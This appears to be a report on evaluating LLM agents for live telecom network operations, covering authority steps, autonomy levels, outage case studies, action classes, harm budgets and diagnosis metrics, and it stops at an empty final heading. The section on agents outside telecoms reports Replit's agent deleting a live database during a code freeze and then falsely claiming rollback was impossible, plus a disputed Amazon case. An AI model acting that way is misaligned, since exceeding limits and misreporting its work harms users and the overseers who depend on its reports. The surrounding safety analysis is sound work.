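# Evaluating LLM agents for live network operations: what to measure and when an agent is safe to act

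## Agents, network operations and the decision to let an agent act

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text one fragment at a time. An LLM agent combines such a model with software that runs it in a loop, in which the agent calls tools to observe a system, decides what to do, and acts. Telecom carriers first used LLMs to summarise alarms and answer engineers' questions, and some now connect agents to the tools that change running networks. A carrier's production network, which carries real customers' traffic, can serve millions of people, and one wrong command can cut many of them off. The carrier therefore has to decide which changes an agent may make, and on what evidence.

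### The network and the people who run it

A mobile carrier's network has three main parts. The radio access network consists of the base stations and antennas that phones connect to. Each base station serves one or more areas called cells, each covered by one set of radio signals. The transport network, mostly optical fibre and routers, carries traffic between the base stations and the core network. The core network checks who a subscriber is, sets up calls and data sessions, keeps track of where each phone is, and connects the carrier to the internet and to other carriers. A bad setting on one cell mostly disrupts service for people nearby, while one in the core can disrupt it for a whole country.

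The network operations centre, or NOC, monitors all of this day and night. Equipment raises an alarm when a part fails or a measurement crosses a threshold, and a single cut fibre can set off hundreds of alarms from the equipment that depended on it. Engineers, helped by software that groups related alarms, work out which ones share a cause and open a ticket, which records the problem, its owner and what they have tried so far. Some problems are fixed remotely, and others need a technician on site. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024), a guide from the industry association of carriers and their suppliers, defines NOC work as everything in planning, maintenance and optimisation that needs nobody on site. An agent can use software tools but can't do physical work, so this is also roughly the limit of what it could take over.

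When a fix or an upgrade needs a new configuration, an engineer normally writes a change request that lists the equipment, the exact commands, their expected effect and how to undo them. A colleague or a review board checks it for errors and conflicts with other work, then schedules the change for a maintenance window, usually at night when traffic is low. Before applying the change, the engineer confirms that the equipment is healthy and saves its current state. Afterwards, the engineer compares alarms and service measurements with the earlier ones and, if they have worsened, performs a rollback, which returns the network to its previous state. Carriers shorten this procedure for routine, low-risk work by approving a whole category of changes once.

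When a network's configuration changes, the intermediate states matter as well as the final one. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of LLMs in network and IT operations, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) point out that finding a correct new configuration is easier than reaching it without breaking something on the way. Reviewers also need some information that isn't stored in a database. In *A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop*, a working draft for an internet research group, Cui, Xing and Zhang (2026) list planned maintenance, exceptions for particular customers, escalation procedures and local tolerance for risk as knowledge that the network's own measurements and documents may not fully contain.

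### How an agent differs from a script

Carriers have automated parts of this work for decades with scripts, which are fixed programs that run set commands under set conditions. A script might restart a base station's power unit whenever a certain alarm has lasted five minutes. A reviewer can read every branch before the script runs, and the same inputs always give the same commands.

Bilal and colleagues call a system agentic when it keeps track of its state across steps, selects its own tools or actions, and carries out plans of several steps, possibly with human approval at some of them. An example makes the mechanism easier to follow. Take an invented carrier with an agent that tunes radio cells, the "cell agent", which makes 20 changes a day; every figure about it, here and later, is made up for illustration. Its job is near to real ones: TM Forum's *Autonomous Networks* (2019) has both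 wireless parameter optimisation and the configuration of neighbouring cells among its examples of work to automate. One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The surrounding software gives the model a goal (fewer dropped calls in one district), a description of the available tools, and the relevant rules.
2. The model writes a request for data, such as the last hour's performance counters for a cell. The software runs the query and adds the result to the text from which the model continues.
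3. The model asks for more. It might fetch the counters of neighbouring cells, find that calls drop as phones move towards one of them, and search the tickets for work nearby.
4. The model writes out a change, for instance to the antenna's tilt, its transmit power, or the signal level at which a phone moves to the next cell.
5. If the software lets the change through, a tool applies it. The model then receives fresh counters and either stops or begins again.

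The model only produces text, and other software turns some of that text into network commands. This makes it possible to add a gate, which is a check outside the agent, done by software or a person, that an action must pass before it reaches the network.

A reviewer cannot read an agent's commands in advance, as they could a script's, because the commands do not exist until the model writes them. The commands can also differ between identical runs. An LLM ordinarily picks each fragment of text by a weighted random draw, and a small early difference can lead to a different query, different evidence and then a different change. Switching off the random draw reduces this variation but does not reliably remove it, because small rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic can still change which fragment the model picks when two are almost equally likely. One good test run therefore shows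 only that one path went well, and the reviewer has to estimate how often the agent goes wrong.

Agents are useful because of the same freedom that causes this trouble. Bilal and colleagues argue that language models suit network operations partly because much of the context for a fault sits in work orders, manuals and handover notes. NVIDIA's *How Telcos Build Autonomous Networks with Agentic AI*, a post from a company that sells software for building agents, sorts operations problems into those with a known solution, those with a known solution that could be improved, and new ones. A script is often enough for the first kind, so an agent's freedom adds little there. It helps most with unfamiliar problems, which are also the hardest to test for. Because an agent both interprets information and acts on it, a misread dashboard or vaguely worded manual that would once have confused an engineer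 can now lead to a change that takes down a service.

Carriers can combine agents with deterministic automation. An agent can pick from a library of reviewed scripts and fill in a few values, which removes much of the uncertainty about what it will send. In June, TM Forum (2026) announced plans for an execution layer for AI agents that would work alongside existing deterministic systems rather than replace them.

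### Five steps of authority

What an agent may do with its conclusions is a separate choice from how it reaches them. Authority can grow in five steps.

| Step | What the agent may do | What people do | The cell agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Query data and documents | Decide on any change and make it | Reports that calls drop between two cells |
| Propose | Draft a specific change | Judge the draft and apply it themselves | Writes a ticket recommending a new antenna tilt |
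| Act after approval | Apply a change once a person has approved it | Approve or refuse each change | Applies the tilt when an engineer agrees |
| Act alone within limits | Apply changes without asking, inside limits fixed in advance | Assign the tasks, check the results, handle whatever falls outside the limits | Retunes a cell that an engineer has assigned to it |
| Run a closed loop | Start work unprompted, apply changes, measure the effect, correct or reverse them | Set the goal and limits, supervise, stop it if necessary | Tunes the whole district continuously |

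Bilal and colleagues describe a similar ladder. They define an agent's authority at each step by three things: the tools that only read, the "write" tools that can change something, and the gates that the agent cannot bypass. They further split the write tools into drafting and applying, so that an agent can prepare a change without being able to make it. The model does not appear in the definition at all. Two carriers could run the same model with the same instructions and give it very different authority.

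Instructing an agent not to act alone is therefore no substitute for withholding the tool that would let it. If the cell agent has a working command for changing tilt, it has the authority to act alone, even if the carrier has instructed it to ask first. Access control, which network equipment already supports, is a better mechanism. Cui and colleagues propose registering each agent as a separate user under an existing access-control standard, with explicit rules on what it may create, read, update, delete or execute, and on which devices.

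Human approval also takes more time than it first appears to. At 20 changes a day and 15 minutes of proper review for each, the cell agent would take up five hours of an engineer's day. The engineer will be tempted to approve faster, and at some speed the review no longer catches anything. Cui and colleagues want a human check on every change, but they count among the open problems how to make review a real control rather than a confirmation click and how to keep reviewers from trusting the machine too readily.

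### TM Forum's six levels

The industry has its own scale, which carriers nearly always use in their announcements. TM Forum divides operations work into five activities: execution, awareness (knowing what is happening), analysis (knowing why), decision, and intent (setting the goal). Each level is defined by which of these activities people do, which the system does, and which they share. The table follows the 2024 definitions.

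| Level | TM Forum's definition, in brief | System alone | Shared | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | The system helps with monitoring; people carry out every dynamic task | – | – | All five |
| 1, assisted | The system executes a specific repetitive subtask from a preset configuration | – | Execution, awareness | Analysis, decision, intent |
| 2, partial | Closed-loop operation of specific units, under certain conditions, by static rules | Execution | Awareness, analysis | Decision, intent |
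| 3, conditional | The system senses changes in real time and adjusts itself in certain domains, by programmable policies | Execution, awareness | Analysis, decision | Intent |
| 4, high | Across domains, the system decides from predictive analysis or closed-loop management, with AI models and continuous learning | Execution, awareness, analysis, decision | Intent | – |
| 5, full | Closed-loop operation across services, domains and the whole lifecycle | All five | – | – |

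The steps of authority do not correspond closely to these levels, because work passes to the machine in nearly opposite orders on the two scales. On TM Forum's scale, the machine takes over execution first and judgement later, as happened with scripted automation. An LLM agent starts with reading and analysis and takes on execution last. A network can be at Level 2 without an LLM, and a read-only agent that diagnoses faults very well need not raise the level if people still make every decision.

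The scales match more closely at higher levels of autonomy. An agent that proposes changes, or applies them after approval, shares the decision with a person, which is characteristic of Level 3. Acting alone within limits and running a closed loop both resemble Level 4, where the system decides and people still help to set the goal. TM Forum's Level 4 target for fault management is to repair automatically whatever can be repaired remotely, but it still requires manual review for certain cases. None of the five steps corresponds to Level 5, where the system sets its own goals in every scenario.

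TM Forum's level definitions have also changed. In 2019 it defined Level 2 by closed loops that use an AI model and left all the analysis at that level to people. By 2024 Level 2 meant static rules, with the analysis shared between people and the system, so level claims from different years may not be comparable.

### Where operators stand in 2026

Most operators are between Levels 2 and 3, according to a March 2026 TM Forum report summarised in Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks, says TM Forum* (2026). In TM Forum's survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21% put their company at Level 3 or above overall, compared with 19% a year earlier. In a sample of that size, two points is two or three people, so the survey is poor evidence of change in either direction. Fierce Network also cited an Accenture study that found 79% of telecom companies still at Level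 0 or 1. The wide gap suggests the two studies measured different things, and TM Forum found its own evaluation tool too subjective and high-level.

Announcements of Level 4 suggest much more progress than the surveys do. TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026) reported 53 Level 4 certifications across 20 operators, up from 15 across six a year before, with 87% of them from Asia. The counts and the surveys can both be right because TM Forum certifies a scenario, meaning one operation in one part of the network, such as fault management in the radio network. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) describes this process. An operator with two certified scenarios can still be at Level 2 or 3 overall. The scope can be even narrower than a scenario. Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia*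 (2026) describes a validation for three of five categories of radio fault.

Operators also choose which scenarios to put forward for assessment, so the scores describe their best work. Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* puts the average score of assessed use cases at 3.7 in 2025, up about 1.1 points in a year, but places most operators at Level 1 to 2 across everything they run. Claims to run without human intervention usually cover only routine operation. In a sample of 50 operators cited by Telecoms Tech News, none had removed the human reviewer from exception handling.

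The main trouble with using an autonomy level to decide whether to let an agent act is that the level records who does the work, not how well it is done. A system that makes all its own decisions, a tenth of them badly, could still match the description of Level 4. Assessors have mostly scored levels from questionnaires and documentary evidence, though in March 2026 TM Forum (2026) announced a partnership that adds testing on live networks in China. That should help, but even a well-tested level applies to a whole scenario, and a scenario such as fault management covers actions as different as restarting one radio unit and rerouting a region's traffic.

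### A good agent and a permitted action

Suppose the cell agent recommends the right change in 98 of 100 past cases. That is some evidence that the agent is good, but it isn't enough to decide whether the agent may tilt a particular antenna tonight. The carrier also needs to know what the two wrong recommendations would have done to customers, how soon anyone would have noticed, and whether a rollback would have worked. The decision also depends on where and when the agent would act. A poor tilt may go unnoticed at three in the morning in a city centre, where neighbouring cells overlap. The same command on the only cell in a valley during a flood could leave people unable to call for help.

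Cui and colleagues make the general point that a recommendation can be a valid configuration and still be unsafe because it rests on old measurements, misinterprets local policy, affects the wrong services or ignores a maintenance window. A better model would make some of these errors less often, but it could not account for the crew on the mast if nobody had recorded the visit. Conversely, a mediocre agent can be safe to use for a small, easily reversed change, provided a reliable gate stops its worst proposals, and carriers may find this point more useful.

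Carriers therefore do best to grant or refuse permission for a whole action class, meaning a set of changes similar in kind, reach and reversibility. This also partly eases a disagreement about human review. Cui and colleagues hold that a person must review every LLM recommendation before it reaches the network, whereas TM Forum's Level 4 leaves the decision to the system, and NVIDIA asks for approval thresholds in higher-risk domains. The argument for universal review is strong where the deciding fact is likely to be something a person knows but nobody has recorded, and much weaker for a small tilt change that software can check and reverse within minutes.

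Bilal and colleagues found that the published evidence is comparatively strong for agents that read and diagnose, but substantially less complete as agents approach changing configurations and running closed loops, where permission matters most. They propose an "operational assurance contract" that ties each step of authority to the evidence and safeguards it requires.

For the cell agent, the decision-maker's work runs in this order:

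1. Define the permission (which settings, on which cells, at what hours) and the harm that the carrier can tolerate.
2. Choose measures that would reveal that harm.
3. Test the agent offline, on question sets and on software copies of a network.
4. Run it on live data while recording its proposals and executing none of them.
5. Work out whether the number of clean trials is large enough to support the permission.
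6. Release the authority in stages, beginning with a small part of the network.
7. Keep watching, and narrow or withdraw the permission when the evidence behind it no longer holds.

In practice, teams will go back and forth between these steps. The first step still has to come before the tests, because a team that has already seen its results can choose a limit that those results meet.

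## Defining the permission and the harm that can be tolerated

A permission states what the agent may do and how much damage the carrier will accept. Both are easier to define after looking at how single changes have disrupted large networks. The four outages below show what a command can do when its sender has enough access. They came from ordinary maintenance by human staff, so they don't show how often an agent would go wrong.

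### What one change can do

On 4 October 2021, a command meant to measure spare capacity on Facebook's backbone, the private network that joins its data centres, disconnected the whole backbone. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that an audit tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. The engineers' backup route into the network was also down, and the failure had broken many of their diagnostic tools. They had to travel to the data centres, where security procedures slowed them down. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, a talk by a Meta engineer (Richard, 2022). The blog post *The Router Change That Deleted Facebook* (2026) repeats a Reuters figure of 3.5 billion affected users, which is probably the size of the user base rather than the number of people who noticed.

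On 8 July 2022, staff at Rogers, a national carrier in Canada, were in the sixth of seven phases of a core network upgrade. While tidying up the configuration of some routers, they deleted a filter that limited how much routing information those routers passed on. The routers then flooded the core routers, which began to fail within two minutes. More than 12 million customers lost mobile and fixed service, and full recovery took about 26 hours. According to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a consultancy's report for the Canadian regulator, Rogers had first rated the project high risk, but its risk algorithm lowered the rating as earlier phases went well. By the sixth phase the rating was low, which exempted the change from laboratory testing and higher approval. The engineers' remote access and most of their phones depended on the failed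 core. They had also made several changes that night, which made it harder to decide which one to reverse, and they took about 14 hours to find the cause.

AT&T's outage of 22 February 2024 spread almost as fast. The carrier applied a change containing a configuration error at 2:42 a.m., and service failed nationwide three minutes later, according to Fierce Network's *FCC says this is what caused AT&T's big outage in February*. The misconfigured equipment had triggered an automatic shutdown of all AT&T's wireless connections, as Broadband Breakfast's *February AT&T Outage Blocked 92 Million Calls FCC Says* (2024) reported. The US regulator, the FCC, criticised AT&T for failing to test, review and approve the change thoroughly. TechRadar's *The FCC reveals what was behind the AT&T outage* reports the regulator's count of 125 million affected devices and over 92 million blocked calls, 25,000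 of them emergency calls. Full restoration took at least 12 hours. Undoing the error was not enough to end the outage, because so many phones then tried to reconnect that they overwhelmed the systems that register them.

Engineers from the supplier Nokia had successfully upgraded 15 of 18 firewalls at Optus in Australia. Before the sixteenth upgrade, on 18 September 2025, an engineer took the firewall out of service as a precaution, but the procedure left out the step that moves its traffic elsewhere. The network automatically rerouted ordinary calls but not emergency calls. For almost 14 hours, about three-quarters of emergency calls from the affected regions failed. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), an engineer's commentary on Kerry Schott's review for the Optus board, describes the checks that failed. Three reviewers missed the omission, the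 change was rated "no impact", and Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, in which a regional failure didn't stand out. Recovery was slow mainly because nobody realised there was a problem for most of the outage. The review found at least ten mistakes, and RNZ (2025) reported that they included incorrect instructions from Optus to Nokia. More than 450 emergency calls failed, and the outage has since been linked to two deaths, according to Information Age's *optus faces 250m triple zero lawsuit*.

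Schott blamed a lack of care and discipline in following procedure. Surfing Complexity objects that the engineer followed the selected procedure exactly as three colleagues had reviewed it. An agent that faithfully followed approved procedures would have caused the same outage.

Agents have already damaged production systems outside telecoms. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor testing Replit's coding agent, reported that it had deleted his live database during a freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. The agent's output then falsely claimed that a rollback was impossible. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion, called it unacceptable and said the company would separate development databases from live ones. A case at Amazon is disputed. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had deleted and recreated an environment,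 interrupting an Amazon Web Services system for 13 hours the previous December. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the interruption affected one service in one region. Carriers can learn from the case even if Amazon is right, because its account means that an agent held permissions nobody had meant to give it.

### Sorting actions into classes

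These cases suggest four properties to record for every action class before deciding how much authority an agent may have over it.

The carrier should measure a tool's **blast radius** by counting the customers at risk from the worst command the tool will accept, which may be far worse than the usual one. If the tool for changing a cell's antenna tilt also accepts a list of cells, the carrier should count the customers served by all the cells in the longest list it will take. Even a command meant only to take a measurement can do widespread damage, as one did in Facebook's 2021 outage.

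**Reversibility.** Restoring service can take much longer than restoring a setting. Facebook brought its services back gradually because a sudden return of traffic could have caused new crashes, and Rogers held phones back from reconnecting for much the same reason. Some actions and their effects can't be undone. An engineer can only wait for a restart to finish, and restoring service doesn't undo the harm from a failed emergency call.

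**Time until a fault shows.** The Rogers fault showed within minutes. According to iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*, the first readings after the change at Optus looked normal. The company learned of the failure about 13 hours later. A delay is worse when an agent keeps making changes in the meantime. At the cell agent's pace, a fault that takes three days to show leaves 60 changes to examine.

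**Dependence on the management network.** Engineers reach their equipment through a management network. A change that breaks this connection may also leave them unable to carry out their rollback plan, as happened at Facebook and Rogers. One defence is a timer on the device that restores the old configuration unless someone confirms the new one. Rogers had not configured this on the routers involved, although Xona Partners was unsure whether it would have helped on the routers that started the flood.

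The table applies the four properties to the invented carrier. All its entries are illustrative.

| Action class | Customers at risk | Undoing it | Effect visible | Can it cut off management access? | Most authority to consider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tilt change, cell with overlapping neighbours | 2,000 | Minutes, with the same tool | Within the hour | No | Act alone within limits |
| Same change, only cell in a valley | 500, with no other coverage | Minutes, once noticed | Slowly, as there are few calls to measure | No | Act after approval |
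| Restart of a radio unit | 6,000 | Impossible; a site visit if it fails to restart | At once | To that unit only | Act after approval |
| Firewall upgrade on the path for voice calls | A region | An hour or more | Perhaps after many hours | Possibly | Propose |
| Routing policy in the core | Everyone | Hours | Within minutes | Yes | Propose |
| Deletion of backups | Everyone | Impossible | Perhaps only when someone needs a backup | No | Read only |

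The first two rows contain the same command, so a class has to specify the place as well as the setting. The carrier also needs a reliable list of which cells have overlapping neighbours. If that list is wrong, the agent can stay within its written permission and still cut off service to a valley.

In each row, the worst property largely decides the authority. Bilal and colleagues suggest a score for individual changes that adds the properties together instead:

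$$\text{Risk}(\Delta) = \alpha\,\text{Blast}(\Delta) + \beta\,\text{Novelty}(\Delta) + \gamma\,\bigl(1 - \text{Coverage}(\Delta)\bigr)$$

Here Δ is the proposed change, novelty is its distance from patterns known to be safe, and coverage is how thoroughly the carrier's tests exercise the affected settings. The carrier chooses the weights α, β and γ, and a gate blocks any change whose score exceeds a threshold. The coverage term is the most useful because a carrier can have thousands of tests without any that exercise the line being edited.

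A sum lets a good score on one property offset a terrible score on another. Suppose each term runs from 0 to 1 and all three weights are one third. A core routing change with the maximum blast radius, a familiar pattern (novelty 0.1) and good tests (coverage 0.9) scores 0.40. A tilt change on a new model of antenna, with a blast radius of 0.01, novelty of 0.8 and coverage of 0.5, scores 0.44, so the formula ranks the tilt change as riskier. Rogers' algorithm made a similar error by letting past successes offset the danger of a routing change. Bilal and colleagues' example conditions for a gate also include a separate cap on the number of affected users. A carrier should apply that cap first and use the score only to compare changes within a class.

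### The operational assurance contract

Once the carrier knows which class an action belongs to, it has to decide what must surround the agent at each level of authority. Bilal and colleagues set this out in their operational assurance contract. For authority level *k* they write

$$\mathcal{C}_k = (\mathcal{T}_k,\ \mathcal{R}_k,\ \mathcal{G}_k,\ \mathcal{U}_k,\ \mathcal{B}_k)$$

where the terms are, in order, the permitted tools, the evidence the agent must collect before it concludes or acts, the gates it cannot bypass, the duties for rollout, rollback and audit, and the budgets. Their four levels are coarser than the five steps of authority used so far. The table condenses their terms.

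| Level | Tools | Required evidence | Gates | Rollout, rollback and audit | Budgets and signs of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only assistant | Search, summarise, suggest queries | Observations with their source and age | Removal of sensitive data, citation rules, rate limits | A record of every query | Few tool calls; evidence found faster; few false citations |
| Analyst | The same, plus diagnostic tools | Competing explanations, with checks for contradictions | Stop rules, escalation, no unsupervised changes | A report that includes the rejected explanations | Bounded time; correct cause ranked near the top |
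| Planner and executor | The same, plus drafting changes and applying a few approved kinds | The exact change, its preconditions, a risk estimate, proof that rollback is ready | Checks on policy and invariants, approval where required | A staged rollout, a rollback plan, a signed record, a period of observation | Bounded risk and time; no broken invariant; quick rollback |
| Closed loop | Continuous reading, and changes within a narrow range | Continuous monitoring, with evidence of the trigger and of recovery | Strict action limits, automatic rollback, constant monitors | A signed log and regular audits of repeated actions | A limit on how often it acts; long-run stability |

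An invariant is a property that must hold before, during and after every change, such as callers being able to reach emergency services. At Optus, emergency calls failed during a firewall upgrade, even though the planned end state, with the upgraded firewall back in service, was harmless.

The budgets limit risk as well as cost. Bilal and colleagues set separate budgets for tool calls, text processed, time, and the risk of committing a forbidden change. When an agent uses up any of them, it must stop, hand over to a person or roll back. An agent that has made 40 queries about one dropped-call problem without settling on a cause probably doesn't understand it, and a limit on queries stops it before it guesses. Other stop rules apply when evidence is missing, a gate fails or observations keep contradicting one another.

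To check whether an agent kept to the contract, a reviewer looks at its trace, the ordered list of tool calls and their results. The trace must contain the required evidence, stay within the budgets and show that every executed action passed its gate. A correct final answer isn't enough. An agent that fixed the cell but skipped the check for a crew on the mast broke the contract, even if nobody was there.

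The contract is a proposed template, and nobody has yet shown that it works in practice. Bilal and colleagues found 13 evaluated operational systems built on LLMs, of which five could draft or make changes. None of the evaluations covered the whole chain of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback. Even a perfectly built gate can check only the properties its designers modelled, and the check is reliable only if the gate's data is current. For example, a gate that tested only whether ordinary calls still connected would have approved the Optus change.

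For the cell agent, the contract turns into a short document. Its figures are again invented.

- **Action:** change the electrical tilt of one cell's antenna by no more than one degree, and never more than two degrees from the planned value.
- **Places:** the 400 cells on a reviewed list of those with overlapping neighbours. The list leaves out cells that serve hospitals or that are covering for a failed neighbour.
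- **Pace:** at most 20 changes a day, and none next to a cell changed in the past hour.
- **Evidence:** performance counters less than 15 minutes old, and a ticket search showing no work on the site.
- **Invariants:** emergency calls stay reachable, and no area loses its last usable signal.
- **Gate:** software that holds its own copy of these limits and refuses anything outside them.
- **Rollback:** the tool saves the old tilt before each change and restores it without needing the agent.
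- **Stops:** the agent loses its write access after one harmful action, two rollbacks in a day, or any failure to record a change.
- **Scope of approval:** this model, these instructions and these tools.

Software enforces the first three entries. Lemkin's freeze shows what can happen when such limits exist only in the agent's instructions. The last entry is there because the evidence for an approval covers only one combination, and a new model may behave differently with the same tools.

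### A budget for harm

The carrier still has to decide how many harmful actions it will tolerate under the permission. An action is harmful if it degrades customers' service, or breaks a stated network rule, beyond a limit set in advance. For the cell agent, the carrier might set that limit at a doubling of the dropped-call rate for ten minutes in the changed cell or any neighbour. The tolerated number should be above zero, because no amount of testing can show that an agent will never cause harm, and the engineers sometimes cause harm too. Suppose the carrier settles on one harmful action a year.

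The agent makes 20 changes a day, or 7,300 a year, so the tolerable rate is 1 in 7,300 executed actions, about 0.014%. This figure can serve as the threshold ε in the risk budget of Bilal and colleagues, which requires the probability of a violation to stay below ε. They leave the carrier to choose ε, and a simple way to do so is to divide the tolerable harm per year by the number of actions per year. If the agent later makes 200 changes a day under the same budget, the tolerable rate falls to 1 in 73,000. An increase in pace is therefore a new permission, even if nothing else about the agent has changed.

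A gate makes the agent's own task easier. If *p* is the share of proposals that are harmful and the gate stops a fraction *s* of them, the carrier needs

$$p\,(1-s) \le \frac{1}{7{,}300}$$

If a gate stops 90% of harmful proposals, *p* can be as high as 1 in 730. The agent could then make ten harmful proposals a year, and the gate would stop nine of them. Showing that an agent meets even this standard takes thousands of clean trials.

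The gate's 90% catch rate needs as much scrutiny as the agent, because it depends on which mistakes the agent makes. Suppose five of the ten harmful proposals a year are blatant and the gate stops 99% of them, while the other five are subtle and it stops 81%. On average it stops 90%, and one harmful action a year gets through. The supplier then delivers a better model that never makes the blatant mistakes. Harmful proposals fall by half, but harmful actions fall only from 1.00 to 0.95 a year, because the gate was already stopping nearly all the blatant ones. A carrier that still assumed 90% would expect 0.50 a year, and would be wrong to relax another safeguard on that basis. The gate is also weakest where it shares the agent's data. If both use the same outdated list of neighbouring cells, the gate will approve the bad changes that the list leads the agent to propose.

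If harmful actions occur independently at an average rate of one a year, the chance of a year with none is 37%, and the chance of a year with two or more is 26%. A carrier that wants 95% confidence of no more than one in a year has to aim for an average of about 0.36 a year, or roughly 1 in 20,500 actions. It should decide which limit it means before testing starts, because the stricter one requires nearly three times as much evidence.

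Counting harmful actions also ignores how much harm each one does. User-minutes, the number of customers affected multiplied by the minutes of disruption, give a rough measure of that harm. A bad tilt that affects 2,000 customers for 10 minutes causes 20,000 user-minutes of disruption. A core failure that affects 2 million for 300 minutes causes 600 million, which is 30,000 times as much.

Rare large failures can therefore outweigh everything else in the budget. If only 1 in 10,000 harmful actions caused a large failure, these failures would add an average of 60,000 user-minutes per harmful action, three times the harm from an ordinary bad tilt. Nobody will detect a 1-in-10,000 event in a few months of testing. The carrier can deal with the risk much more easily by denying the agent's credentials any access to core equipment. In general, a hard limit on blast radius is worth more than a modest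 improvement in the agent's accuracy and is far easier to verify.

User-minutes are a poor measure of harm from failed emergency calls. If each of the roughly 450 failed calls at Optus counted as ten lost minutes, the total would be 4,500 user-minutes. That is less than a quarter of the total for the invented tilt mistake, even though the outage was linked to two deaths. The Australian regulator, ACMA (2026), has taken Optus to court over alleged breaches on 1,005 occasions. A carrier should keep emergency access out of the harm budget and treat it as an invariant, so that reducing harm elsewhere can never justify losing it. For the same reason, each action class should have its own budget. Otherwise, low harm from tilt changes could seem to permit more harm from changes in the core.

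### The human baseline

A limit of one harmful action a year is arbitrary, and many people would rather compare the agent with the engineers who do the work now. On this view, the agent only needs a lower change-failure rate (the share of changes that cause a problem) than the engineers. Rejecting an agent that makes half as many mistakes as they do would mean accepting more outages for customers. The four outages partly support this argument, since careful organisations with review procedures caused all of them.

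The Rogers and Optus cases don't supply the rate. Rogers had one failure in six phases and Optus had one in 16 upgrades, but these aren't typical failure rates, because projects that succeed don't get public reports. Carriers rarely publish their rates, and the best-known figures come from software teams. In the 2024 survey by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, the share of changes that needed a fix or a rollback ranged from about 5% in the best-performing group to about 40% in the worst. These figures are self-reported, and a change that needed a fix may have harmed no customer. The figure of 1 in 7,300 looks much stricter than these rates, but it counts something different.

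A carrier can get a better estimate from its own tickets by counting how many past tilt changes of the same size, on the same kind of cell, were harmful. It would apply the same definition of harm to the service data from those hours. Suppose the engineers made 7,000 such changes over several years and four were harmful, a rate of 1 in 1,750. Colleagues had already caught some mistakes in review, so this rate should be compared with the rate for changes the agent executes after its gate. The mix of work also has to match, because an agent given the easier cells will look better than it is.

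Even a fair comparison of error rates leaves out how quickly errors are repeated and whether they are correlated. An agent can repeat a mistake faster than a person can notice it, although limiting how fast it acts removes much of that risk. Correlated errors are harder to deal with, because copies of one model are likely to misread the same thing in the same way, whereas fifty engineers make different mistakes on different nights. Suppose a supplier's update changes the meaning of a counter, and every tilt change the agent makes afterwards is harmful. If the carrier takes three days to notice, the agent makes 60 harmful changes, as many as its budget allows in 60 years. This could happen even if its measured error rate before the update was far lower than the engineers'.

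Unfamiliar errors are a problem because carriers developed their checks to catch human ones. Reviewers know that tired colleagues mistype addresses and skip steps, but they have less practice with a fluent, complete change request based on a measurement from the wrong cell. This disadvantage should shrink as reviewers gain experience, and it doesn't apply to a gate that tests the change itself. Human engineers also have correlated failures. The three reviewers at Optus all missed the same omission.

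The human error rate should be the minimum standard. If the agent does worse than the engineers on the same class of change, there is little reason to let it act alone unless waiting for a slower, more accurate repair would harm customers more. If it does better, the carrier still needs limits on blast radius and pace, because many errors can occur at once even when the average rate is low. For the cell agent, the budget of 1 in 7,300 is about four times stricter than the invented rate of 1 in 1,750 for engineers. A carrier could reasonably relax the budget towards the human rate for tilt changes that a gate can reverse within minutes. The case for relaxing it is much weaker for core routing, where one error can use up more than a lifetime's budget.

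## Choosing the measures

The cell agent's budget of one harmful action in 7,300 is useful only if the carrier can detect harmful actions from its data. A success rate isn't enough, because an agent can leave a street without signal for an hour and still finish its task correctly. It can also fail a task without touching the network. The carrier has to measure what the agent concludes, what it does to the network during the task, and how it behaves when it is unsure.

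### Diagnosis

In a diagnosis, the agent determines whether anything is wrong (detection), where the fault is (localisation) and why it happened (root cause). Suppose calls drop as phones move between two cells. The agent has to work out whether the drop rate is abnormal, which cell is responsible, and whether the cause is the antenna's tilt or a water-damaged cable, which adjusting the tilt would not fix.

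*SADE* (2026), a paper on a troubleshooting agent, takes its measures from NIKA, the benchmark described in *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (2025). One of these is detection accuracy, the share of cases in which the agent correctly answers whether there is a fault. This depends heavily on the mix of cases. If 90 of 100 cases contain a fault, an agent that reports a fault every time scores 90%. A carrier should therefore report both the share of real faults the agent finds and the share of healthy networks in which it reports a fault. *FaulT-Bench* (2026) includes cases for measuring the second rate, in which someone files a ticket about a network that is working.

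For root causes, *SADE* uses the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the agent's suggested causes that are real) with recall (the share of the real causes that it suggests):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a fault has two causes and the agent suggests three, one of them right, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4. F1 counts all wrong causes equally, whether they would lead to one more query or to the restart of a healthy base station. Another LLM scores localisation from 1 to 5. Bilal and colleagues accept LLM judges only as a supplementary signal, and there is little need for one here, since a program can check whether the agent named the faulty device.

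RCA@k is the share of incidents in which a real cause appears among the agent's first *k* suggestions. An engineer can work from a list of five suggestions, but an agent that acts on its own conclusion will usually act on the first. A carrier considering giving an agent write access should therefore look at RCA@1.

All these scores need cases with known answers. In a test, the team knows the cause because it injected the fault. Past tickets are less reliable, because the recorded cause may be only what an engineer believed when closing the ticket. An agent can also find the right cause by guessing. To detect this, Bilal and colleagues propose checking how much of the agent's causal explanation evidence supports, and whether the agent ran tests that could have disproved it.

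### The final state and the states before it

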